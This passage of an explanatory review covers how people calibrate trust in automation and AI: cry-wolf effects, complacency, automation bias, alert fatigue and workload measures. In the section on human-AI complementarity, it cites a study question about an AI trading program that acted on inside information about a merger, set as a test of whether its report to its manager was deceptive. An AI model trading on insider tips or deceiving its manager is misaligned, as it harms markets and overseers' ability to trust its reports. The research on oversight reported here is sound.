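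These advisers were told to persuade people, with false information if necessary, and a language model in an office normally isn't. On the other hand, an adviser that is always wrong ought to be easier to catch than one that gets a single figure wrong in a long draft.

Studies of ordinary use suggest the same, though their evidence is weaker. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people wrote with the help of a language model, and their trust in it rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale. Their belief in their own ability fell by about the same amount. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users how their trust had changed after hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. Of those who answered, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant loss. Some of the last group apparently first learned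 about hallucinations from an example in the survey. But users who already expected such errors may have had no reason to lower their trust, and only 3% expressed unrestricted trust.

### Too harsh or too forgiving?

The two views differ mainly because they describe different conditions. People tend to lose too much trust in a machine when they see the result of every attempt, expected near-perfection and can use their own judgment instead. They tend to keep too much trust when they cannot check the machine, when an emergency leaves no time to think or when they see no alternative. They may also trust it too much when the evidence is in front of them but hard to check. Dreslin and Baweja describe an experiment in which 175 people compared images with a machine's help. The participants generally rejected its wrong advice, but accepted some when it looked convincing, particularly for images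 with too much detail.

A drone operator who sees every false mark but never learns about most of the missed vehicles might trust the detector too little when it marks a vehicle and too much when it marks nothing.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisers. The 263 people who received advice learned the right answer after each question. When the adviser had been right on all four earlier questions, 90% of people accepted the language model's answer on the last one, and 51% accepted a human's. When the adviser had been right on only two, the figures were 55% and 45%. Acceptance fell by 35 percentage points for the language model and by 6 for the human advisers, which supports the view that people hold errors against machines more than against people. However, the language model with the poor record was no less persuasive than a human with the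 same record. Part of its influence may have come from its arguments, since its messages were about four times as long as the humans'.

A computer simulation seems to support the view that people forgive too much. Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of five people and five robots in five scenarios. The team with the least reliable robots ended with the highest trust, which Kalluri presents as a warning about overtrust. No real people took part, and the starting values largely explain the result:

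| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at start (0–100) | Trust at end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 |

In Kalluri's simulation, trust started at 70 in the team with the unreliable robots and at 20 in the team with the best robots. It rose least in the first team and most in the second. When Kalluri varied only reliability, more reliable robots produced more trust. Trust rose even with unreliable robots because the model's rules let gains outweigh losses. At 30% reliability, the simulated people lost only about half as much trust as they gained, although each failure weighed 1.5 times as much as a success. The simulation shows what such rules imply, but it is not evidence that people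 come to trust unreliable robots.

### Measuring calibration

To tell whether trust is too high or too low, we need to measure it on the same scale as the machine's performance. We cannot compare a score of 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire with a reliability of 90%. A better approach is to ask the drone operator, "Of the next 100 objects the detector marks, how many will be vehicles?" For the detector in the earlier example, where vehicles are rare, the right answer is about 15 or 16. An operator who has heard that the detector is 90% reliable and answers 90 overestimates the number by about 75. A separate question about unmarked objects would show whether the operator also misjudges how many of those are vehicles.

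A group's average estimate of a machine's reliability can hide individual errors. If half the operators think an 80% reliable machine is right 95% of the time and the other half think 65%, their average is exactly right, but each operator is off by 15 points. We should therefore calculate each person's error, ignore its sign and then take the average. We should also keep the signed errors, because they show who trusts the machine too much and who trusts it too little.

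If people use the machine at two or more levels of reliability, we can also measure the resolution of their trust, or how closely it follows changes in reliability. In the ten-trial example, trust was 0.75 for the 90% detector and 0.47 for the 60% one. Trust differed by 28 points and reliability by 30, so resolution was good, although the operator trusted both detectors too little.

Some methods of analysis make trust look better calibrated than it is. Yu and colleagues rescaled each person's trust ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. This makes people easier to compare, but it stretches everyone's ratings over the same range. Even if the rescaled trust matches the machine's accuracy, we can't tell much from that about whether trust was too high overall. Participants also estimated the machine's accuracy directly, and those estimates do not have this problem.

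Questionnaire answers can also suggest that people have adjusted their trust when their decisions have not changed. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students without feedback correctly rated the always-right adviser as wrong less often than the others (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed all the advisers equally often. So a trial should also record decisions, and compare how often people accept the machine's output when it is right and when it is wrong. In the first experiment, students accepted the adviser's last answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% when it was false. The difference was not significant, and it gives no sign that they could tell good advice from bad.

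A single decision is a poor measure of trust, because people with the same level of trust often decide differently. Yu and colleagues recommend using the share of decisions that agree with the machine over a series of trials. Trust ratings also need repeating, since a single rating at the end hides any earlier fall and recovery, but asking after every trial interrupts the work. The typical error of Guo and Yang's model was 0.059 when it received a rating every second trial, 0.072 with one every tenth trial, and 0.085 with one every 25th. For a task with many short trials, asking after about every tenth trial loses little accuracy.

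## How false alarms and misses change what people do

Suppose the drone operator has to steer the aircraft as well as look for vehicles. When the detector marks something, the operator must decide whether to leave the steering and look. If most of the recent marks were shadows, the operator finishes the turn first or doesn't look at all. Researchers call this drop in compliance after false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. It mainly harms the search for vehicles, because the operator also responds late to correct marks.

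Misses change what the operator does when the detector is silent. An operator who knows that the detector overlooks vehicles cannot assume that an unmarked field is empty, and has to keep searching it. The operator therefore relies on the detector less, and steers worse because searching takes attention. But if the detector rarely gives false alarms, the operator has no reason to hesitate when a mark appears.

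Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance in 2001. In the simplest version of his distinction, false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. Dixon and Wickens tested this in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), which reports two experiments with 32 and 24 people, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched gauges for system failures, with an automatic alert to help them monitor the gauges. Schuler puts the reliability of the two imperfect alerts at 67%, one with five false alarms and the other with five misses. People whose alert gave false alarms did worse at handling system failures, and people whose alert missed failures did worse at their other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

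### Where people look

Eye tracking shows these shifts of attention more directly. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly similar missions. One group had no alerts for system failures, one had perfect alerts, and two had alerts that the researchers rated as 60% reliable. Over ten real failures, one of the 60% reliable alert systems gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

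| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the target window | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose alerts missed failures watched the gauges more than pilots who had no alerts, which left them less time to search for targets. When an alert sounded, they looked at the gauges as quickly as pilots with perfect alerts. Pilots who had many false alarms took 16 seconds to look, and Wickens and colleagues estimate that they then spent another 7.5 seconds checking that the failure was real.

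The harm from unreliable alerts depended on workload. In quiet periods, all four groups detected every failure, and any kind of alert made detection faster. Both unreliable systems left pilots worse off than having no alerts, but only when the pilots were busy inspecting a target. Pilots also protected their most important task, as alert reliability had little effect on how well they flew to their destinations. The groups were small, and the percentages of time spent looking at each display add up to more than 100%, so the differences between groups matter more than the exact figures.

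Pilots whose alert system gave many false alarms watched the gauges almost as much as pilots who had no alerts. This did not fit the simple theory, because the system caught nine of the ten failures, so pilots had little reason to watch the gauges while it was silent.

### Why false alarms can reduce reliance too

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms also make people distrust an alarm's silence. They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while checking whether a gauge was within a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. After practice, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

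A quarter of the students had no aid, and a quarter had a perfect one. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials, and they knew which kind of error to expect:

| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Right silences | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 40 | 32 |

The first aid gave false alarms but never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. Had they done so, they should have tracked the target as well as students with a perfect aid, but they tracked it much worse, even in trials with no alert and no failure. In the seconds before any alert or failure, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and roughly 100 to 130 for the other two groups. Contrary to the simple theory, false alarms did harm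 tracking. They did not clearly harm it more than misses did, because the difference between the two unreliable aids was not statistically significant.

False alarms also hurt performance on the gauge task more than misses did. Students whose aid often gave false alerts took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, compared with about 0.4 seconds for students whose aid was perfect or only missed failures. Students with the false-alarm aid were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid. Students whose aid missed failures caught 95% of those failures themselves, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of students working alone.

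Counting only how often people accepted alerts would have missed much of this effect. Students who had many false alarms still accepted 93% of the true alerts, but their slow responses suggest that they checked the gauge first. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues suggest three reasons why false alarms reduced reliance. First, the aid that gave false alarms interrupted students 72 times, compared with 8 times for the aid that missed failures. However, the tracking measurements stopped before any alert in a trial, so the disruption would have had to carry over from earlier trials. Second, students may have looked at the gauge in advance so that they could judge the next alert quickly, but their responses were slower. Third, false alarms may be so noticeable and annoying that people stop believing the machine in general, even when it gives no alert. This third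 explanation, an example of what Lee and See call low specificity of trust, seems the most likely, but the experiment did not test it separately.

The aid was also extremely poor, giving a false alarm in 80% of the trials in which nothing was wrong. The experiment, which had eight students in each group, is good evidence that false alarms can reduce reliance, but weak evidence of how much they would reduce it with a better aid.

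### Following, checking and ignoring

People who doubt an alert can check it, ignore it or act on it anyway. Schuler pooled 22 studies in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task, and separated people who followed the aid "blindly" from those who cross-checked it first. The better the machine's predictive value, the more often people followed it blindly:

| What people did | Predictor | Change for a 10-point rise in the predictor |
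|---|---|---|
| Followed an alert without checking | Positive predictive value | +7.4 points |
| Cross-checked an alert | Positive predictive value | −5.2 points |
| Accepted silence without checking | Negative predictive value | +8.9 points |
| Cross-checked during silence | Negative predictive value | −9.0 points |

The slopes of 0.74 for compliance and 0.89 for reliance did not differ significantly. The figures for blind behaviour come from 12 articles on alerts and 9 on silences, but only 3 articles measured how often people checked alerts and only 2 measured how often they checked silences. There is therefore much less evidence that people check more as the machine gets worse, although the direction is what we would expect.

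In Schuler's data, people checked the machine more often than they followed it blindly when fewer than about 70% of its alerts were correct, and followed it blindly more often above that level. For silences, the crossover was at about 60%. These figures are averages across very different tasks. They describe when people change their behaviour, and the machine may stop being useful at a different point.

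A small rise in misses can change behaviour as much as a large rise in false alarms. In a simulated chemical plant that Schuler describes, Gérard and Manzey found that blind compliance fell by about 25% when the positive predictive value dropped from 90% to 70%. Blind reliance fell by the same amount when the negative predictive value dropped only from 98% to 93%. The researchers thought people were trying especially hard not to overlook a problem. This is consistent with the finding that false alarms do more damage overall, because people who watch closely for misses may catch most of them.

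The cry wolf effect also depends on whether people can check the alarms. In four further experiments with a simulated plant, Manzey and colleagues (2014) found that people ignored many alarms when few were true and people could not check them. When they could look at the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even if looking took more effort. But when their other task became more demanding, they started ignoring alarms again.

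Ignoring alarms can be a sensible response to a heavy workload. Schuler sets out a rule by Jessie Yang for people who can always find the truth by checking. Let c be the cost of a check, M the loss from ignoring a true alert instead of acting on it, and F the loss from acting on a false alert instead of ignoring it. Checking is best when the positive predictive value is between

c / M and 1 − c / F

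When the burden of checking is small enough for this range to exist, people should act without checking if the predictive value is above the range and ignore the alert if it is below. Suppose the drone operator loses 20 points for ignoring a real vehicle, 5 for acting on a false mark and 1 for checking. The operator should check if between 5% and 80% of the marks are true. The detector in the earlier example has a predictive value of 15.5%, so the operator should check every mark. If steering becomes so demanding that a check loses 4 points, the operator should ignore the marks, because ignoring one would lose 3.1 points on average, compared with 4 for checking and 4.2 for acting without checking.

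An operator who ignores marks under these conditions is responding sensibly to a poor detector. Telling the operator to pay more attention would make the team do worse, but a quicker way to check the marks would help.

### When false alarms do less harm

Professional air traffic controllers did not show the cry wolf effect in a study of their normal work. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, which warn that two aircraft are about to come too close. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, and the rate varied between the five control centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft there did not come too close more often.

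A likely reason these controllers behaved differently from the students with the hard-to-read gauge is that they were already watching the aircraft. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they did not need to stop another task and work out what was happening. They also had training and experience that the students lacked. The share of false alerts cannot explain the difference, because 44% of the alerts those students heard were false. However, with only five centres, a link between false alerts and behaviour would be hard to detect, and the centres may have differed in other ways.

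There may be a limit to how many false alerts controllers can tolerate. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a system in West African upper airspace in which 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months were false. A controller can learn almost nothing from such an alert, and the American results are of little use in predicting how people would respond to it.

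Estimates of unnecessary alerts can also be hard to interpret. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in American en route centres were nuisance alerts. They based this partly on how often and when controllers responded. If controllers ignored some alerts that needed a response because so many others had been unnecessary (the cry wolf effect), this method could wrongly count those alerts as nuisances.

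Baggage screening is another exception. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, gave people a 95% reliable aid for a simulated screening task and varied whether it tended towards false alarms or misses. False alarms did no more harm than misses. This aid made far fewer errors than the ones in the drone and gauge experiments, so people had less reason to distrust it. Participants also had only one task, so checking an alert did not take them away from another.

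More false alarms can help if they come with fewer misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots track a target while watching for nearby aircraft. In each of two experiments, the alert was wrong in 20 of 80 cases, making it 75% reliable. The first experiment's alert made 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and the second's made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked the target better.

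Wickens and Colcombe expected the lower alert threshold to affect tracking in two opposite ways. Pilots could leave the traffic display alone for longer because the alert missed fewer conflicts, but it interrupted them more often. In this task the benefit outweighed the interruptions. A slow response could also improve accuracy, because as two aircraft approach each other it becomes easier to tell whether they will come too close. A delay would be more dangerous if the operator had to respond at once.

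The choice between a detector that gives more false alarms and one that misses more depends partly on how much work it takes to check each alarm. For example, a detector might mark possible vehicles for a drone operator who is also steering. If the operator can judge a mark at a glance, it may be worth accepting more false marks to miss fewer vehicles. If checking a mark means zooming in and losing sight of the flight path, the extra false marks may delay the operator's response to real vehicles and make the steering worse.

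People can also learn to treat alerts and silences separately. In a drone simulation with 125 students, Schuler varied the share of alerts that were right (positive predictive value) from 18% to 67%, and the share of silences that were right (negative predictive value) from 96% down to 75%. Over 100 trials, students adjusted their response to each according to how often it was right. They learned the result after every trial, which probably made this easier than it would be in most workplaces.

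### What "alert fatigue" means in hospitals

Hospital software warns doctors about problems such as dangerous combinations of drugs. Medical researchers use the term "alert fatigue" when doctors dismiss these warnings because there are too many or because most are irrelevant. Even a well-rested doctor can have alert fatigue. Suggested causes include mental overload, distrust and getting used to the alerts, but researchers cannot tell which is responsible just by counting dismissed alerts.

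Researchers rarely define how to measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026) and found only one that defined a measure, which was the number of alerts. Ten of the reviews reported how often doctors overrode alerts, but only three reported whether those decisions were appropriate. If 90% of a hospital's alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who overrides 90% of them may be making no mistakes.

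Mistaking other problems for alert fatigue can lead to the wrong remedy. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which doctors wrongly overrode drug interaction alerts more often than other types, though they overrode some other types more often overall. General alert fatigue should have produced similar override rates for every type. Doctors may have underestimated the danger of the interactions, perhaps because the alerts were poorly designed. If so, showing the severity more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts, which could also remove some that doctors need.

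Ray and colleagues recommend measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from a baseline, after allowing for other causes. This would separate sensible overrides from harmful ones, but nobody has yet validated the measure. It would also miss a system so poor that doctors ignored it from the first day, because their response rate would already be low at baseline.

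### The gap between stated trust and use

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested whether trust in automation predicted its use among 17 military aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Working on a computer, the aviators had to track a target, manage resources, monitor systems and handle communications at the same time. They could switch on automation for any task at any time, and a prompt offered it when their performance dropped. Each aviator completed four five-minute trials, two with 70% reliable automation and two with 90%.

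Neither aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how long they left the automation on. The type of job mattered more. Aviators switched on automation unprompted for resource management in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. The first two jobs needed constant adjustment, which may have made help more attractive. Aviators were also more likely to accept a prompt when they rated their workload as high.

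For every extra 10% of the time that the automation was on, the aviators' task score rose by an average of 1.06 points, but their rated workload barely changed. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept supervising the automation, so it helped them do more without making the work feel easier. Because the aviators chose when to use the automation, this result does not prove that using it more would improve everyone's score.

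Reliability made no significant difference to how much the aviators used the automation. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators may have considered both 70% and 90% good enough. The five-minute trials may also have been too short for them to notice the difference, or 17 people may have been too few to reveal a moderate effect. The study suggests that the aviators used the less reliable automation about as often, but it doesn't show that the automation helped them as much, because it reports no test of whether reliability affected trust, workload or task scores.

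## Why people miss errors when the machine is usually right

People have good reason to check a machine that often fails. When it rarely fails, they check it less often, expect fewer errors and get less practice at the task, so they may catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. An office worker who finds a wrong figure in every fifth draft will probably keep checking the figures, but after fifty clean drafts may only skim the next one. A more reliable machine therefore reduces errors in the finished work only if the share people catch does not fall too far.

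### Looking less and expecting less

Checking less can be a reasonable response to a better machine. If 20% of drafts contain an error, a worker who checks carefully finds one in every five drafts. If only 5% do, the worker finds one in every 20, so the same effort finds a quarter as many errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon showing that employers have to pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as an AI system becomes more accurate.

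Even people who look at every case catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found it among people who labelled images, and adding people did not always help. In one study where 10% of the images were targets, groups overlooked more of them as the number of judgements per image rose from one to seven. Pooling judgements by majority vote makes misses more common when most people overlook the target. If three reviewers each catch 40% of errors independently, a majority vote catches only 35%. Letting any one of them reject a case would catch 78%, but would also reject more good work.

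Signal detection theory gives one explanation. The rule for setting a detector's threshold also applies to a person checking a machine: the rarer the errors, the stronger the evidence should be before the person calls something an error. Suppose a checker can tell right output from wrong with a d′ of 2, pays full attention and tries to make as many right decisions as possible:

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors caught | Undetected errors per 1,000 cases |
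|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 76 |
| 5% | 32% | 34 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |

As the machine improves, this checker catches a steeply falling share of its errors, but the number that get through also falls steeply. Expecting few errors is not enough by itself to cancel the benefit of a better machine. The checker would also have to fail in some other way, such as not looking or losing the skill to recognise an error.

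### Complacency and automation bias

In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey brought together two strands of research on these failures. Complacency means not monitoring a machine or checking its output enough, as when a drone operator stops searching fields the machine hasn't marked. Automation bias means letting the machine's advice replace a proper look at the evidence, so that a person follows wrong advice or fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator shows this bias when they look at a shadow the machine has marked and accept it as a truck.

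Complacency and automation bias overlap, because someone who accepts advice without checking it shows both. Parasuraman and Manzey explained complacency and most automation bias as problems of attention. The distinction still matters, because reminding people to check may help those who don't look but not those who look and still accept the wrong answer.

People's beliefs about who made an error can also affect whether they correct it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 teachers. The teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI system, rather than a person, had given it.

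Looking for more evidence does not always help people catch errors. In an experiment described in *Confirmation bias: a challenge for scalable oversight*, people knew that an AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

### The first failure

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested what happens when an aid gives its first wrong answer after a run of right ones. They trained 56 engineering students to look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, the students had to find the cause and order the right repair. Three groups of 14 had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a fourth group worked without one. The researchers warned the aided groups that the aid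 was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) ordered the wrong repair. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Eleven of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues called this "looking but not seeing". Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, apparently because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right.

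The aid still improved accuracy overall. Students who had it diagnosed nearly all of the first 18 faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without it. Including the last fault, which the aid misdiagnosed, they got about 18.6 of 19 right, against 17.3 for the unaided group. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much worse a mistake on the last fault is than the mistakes the aid prevented.

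A second experiment, with 88 students, varied how many correct diagnoses came just before the final failure and whether students had already seen the aid fail once. The table gives the number who followed the final wrong diagnosis:

| Correct diagnoses just before the failure | Had never seen the aid fail | Had seen it fail once |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

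Seeing the machine fail once cut these mistakes from 20% to 5%. The length of the run of correct answers made no significant difference, and students who had never seen a failure did slightly better after the longer run. The experiment therefore does not support the common idea that people become more careless with every correct answer. However, it lasted only hours, and operators may use the same machine for years.

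The researchers also stopped the simulation after the final failure and asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything they needed to. Four had opened all the readings but could not report them correctly, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

The early failure sharply lowered students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. As their trust returned, they kept opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure. A visible error can therefore be useful if it teaches people to check and does little harm.

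### When the machine does more of the work

People can also lose the ability to take over. In the first life-support experiment, the most automated aid carried out the repair and controlled the system once the student approved its plan. After two hours with it, students were slightly worse at stabilising the system by hand than at the start, while students with simpler aids had improved. None of the groups got worse at diagnosing faults, so students seem to have got out of practice only at the work the machine had done for them.

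Onnasch, Manzey and two colleagues later pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a machine as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage or took over later stages. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two rankings agree.

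| What they compared with the degree of automation | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Performance when people had to take over after a breakdown | −0.34 | 9 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |

More automation generally helped with routine work but made breakdowns harder to handle. The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing machines that only analysed information with machines that also chose actions. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure is based on very little data.

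These results are about how much work the machine does, not how often it is wrong. A breakdown is also easier to notice than wrong advice. In the life-support experiment, 36% to 50% of each aided group followed the wrong diagnosis, and the rate did not differ significantly between the simplest aid and the most automated one. Giving the machine less to do may therefore keep people in practice without making them better at spotting bad advice.

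### How a steady average can hide lost corrections

Overall accuracy can stay almost the same while people become much worse at correcting the machine. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found this in 35,613 judgements by 416 people. The 3,957 questions included whether an AI system's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which answers to a factual question were true. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer from three people working alone and from three people with each of two AI assistants.

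One assistant used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to suggest up to three answers with short reasons. The researchers showed the suggestions in random order and hid the model's confidence, to discourage people from just taking its top answer. Even so, on questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with it. On questions Sonnet got right, help raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it.

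The two effects nearly cancel because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions. The gain applies to about two thirds of the questions and the larger loss to the other third:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 percentage points

Per 1,000 questions, people's right answers divide up like this:

| | Sonnet right (653) | Sonnet wrong (347) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
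| With help | 546 | 71 | 617 |
| Difference | +48 | −56 | −8 |

With a more accurate model, the loss would be harder to see in overall accuracy. If Sonnet had been right 90% of the time and the two effects had stayed the same size, overall accuracy would have risen by about 5 points, even though people would still have corrected far fewer of its errors.

The other assistant used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to break each question into smaller ones and fill in most of the answers. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on the questions that Gemini got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

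For example, one question in the study was about a trading program that had received inside information about a merger, bought shares and mentioned the tip in its report to its manager. All three people who worked alone gave the reference answer, that the report was not deceptive. All three who saw Sonnet's suggestions said that it was deceptive, though on average they were less confident than those who worked alone.

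The comparison has several weaknesses. Shi and colleagues could not establish that they had assigned people to the groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People without help never saw the model's answers, so the 36.7% is how often they were right where the model was wrong, not how often they saw an error and rejected it. The assistants also had no web search, while the models they were compared with could search on some factual questions. On one set of 300 such questions, accuracy with Sonnet's suggestions fell by 26 points, which more than accounts for the overall decline.

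The researchers also deliberately chose difficult questions, and the model got a third of them wrong. A good autopilot errs much less often, so the study is better evidence about how people copy advice than about how they respond to rare errors.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a smaller, earlier study, found a milder effect on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong. So help from an AI does not always make people worse at correcting it, but in both studies most or all of the benefit came on questions the AI could already answer.

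### Two machines with the same number of undetected errors

In a hypothetical example, an office can choose between two language models that make at most one error per case. The first makes an error in 20% of cases, and staff catch 80% of the errors. The second makes an error in 5% of cases, but staff catch only 20% of the errors because they have come to expect good work.

| Per 1,000 cases | Less reliable model | More reliable model |
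|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 50 |
| Errors caught | 160 | 10 |
| Undetected errors | 40 | 40 |
| Apparent reliability | 84% | 99% |
| Actual reliability | 80% | 95% |

The number of undetected errors is the number of cases × the error rate × the share of errors that people miss. With the more reliable model, staff make 150 fewer corrections, but clients receive just as many errors. Clients would receive fewer if staff caught more than 20% of that model's errors.

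The number of errors also depends on the amount of work. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

The example also suggests that errors erode trust only when people notice them. Staff see 160 errors from one model and 10 from the other, so they will probably trust the second more. The second is more reliable, but they would think it was wrong in 1% of cases when it was wrong in 5%. The 40 errors that nobody noticed would not lower anyone's trust in either model, however much they harmed clients.

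This is consistent with the evidence that errors lower trust when people notice them. But a manager who worries mainly about falling trust might prefer a model whose errors are harder to notice.

The example also doesn't prove that people usually miss as many errors with a better machine as with a worse one. For that to happen, the share of errors caught would have to drop from 80% to 20%, but the same improvement in the machine lowered it only from 62% to 32% for the attentive checker described earlier. In the life-support experiment, 57% of the aided students still caught the aid's first error.

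## Whether an unreliable machine raises workload, stress and fatigue

An office worker who keeps checking a machine's drafts catches more errors, but checking takes effort. The evidence is mixed on whether this effort makes the work more demanding and tiring. People usually take longer when a machine often makes errors, but they do not always rate the work as more demanding, and very few experiments have tested whether the errors make them tired.

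### The extra work

Machine errors can add several kinds of work, and no single measure detects them all. The table uses the example of the factory worker and the robot arm.

| Extra work | Example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Glancing at the arm while fitting a bearing | Eye tracking, or performance on a second task |
| Cross-checking | Comparing a gear's part number with the plan | Decision time, records of what the worker looked up |
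| Diagnosing | Finding out whether the arm chose the wrong bin or the bin held the wrong gears | Time from noticing the error to finding its cause |
| Recovering | Clearing the fault and restarting the arm | Time until normal work resumes, heart measurements |
| Redoing | Opening the gearbox and replacing the gear | Records of repeated work |

The worker has to watch the arm and check the gears even when the arm makes no mistake, because nobody knows which deliveries will be wrong. People diagnose an error, recover from it and redo the work only if someone notices it. A study that measures people just after each error will therefore miss much of the burden of working with an unreliable machine.

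A second task can reveal that people are monitoring the machine, because it competes for the same attention. Tracking the moving target competed with monitoring in this way in the experiment with the hard-to-read gauge.

Response times show that something took longer, but not why. A worker who takes ten seconds to accept a gear may be reading its part number or just hesitating. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* notes more generally that behaviour does not directly measure mental effort. Ratings measure it more directly, but they are open to bias, and collecting them interrupts the work.

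### Workload ratings

The NASA-TLX questionnaire has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own performance. In the version that *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* describes, people rate each from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, and the workload score is the average. In the weighted version, people also compare the scales in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, so

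workload = sum of (rating × number of times chosen) / 15

Either score can hide a large change in one scale. If the robot's errors raise a worker's frustration by 30 points and change nothing else, the simple average rises by only 5 points. The weighted score rises by 0 to 10 points, depending on how often the worker chose frustration.

*Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* reports that drivers with low trust in automation rated their cognitive load at 5.58, compared with 3.83 for drivers with high trust, and their effort at 5.63, compared with 3.96. The other four scales did not differ significantly, so the overall scores were much closer, at 4.88 and 4.24. The difference in trust may not have caused the difference in workload, because people who find driving harder may also be slower to trust a machine with it.

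### Signs of stress in the body

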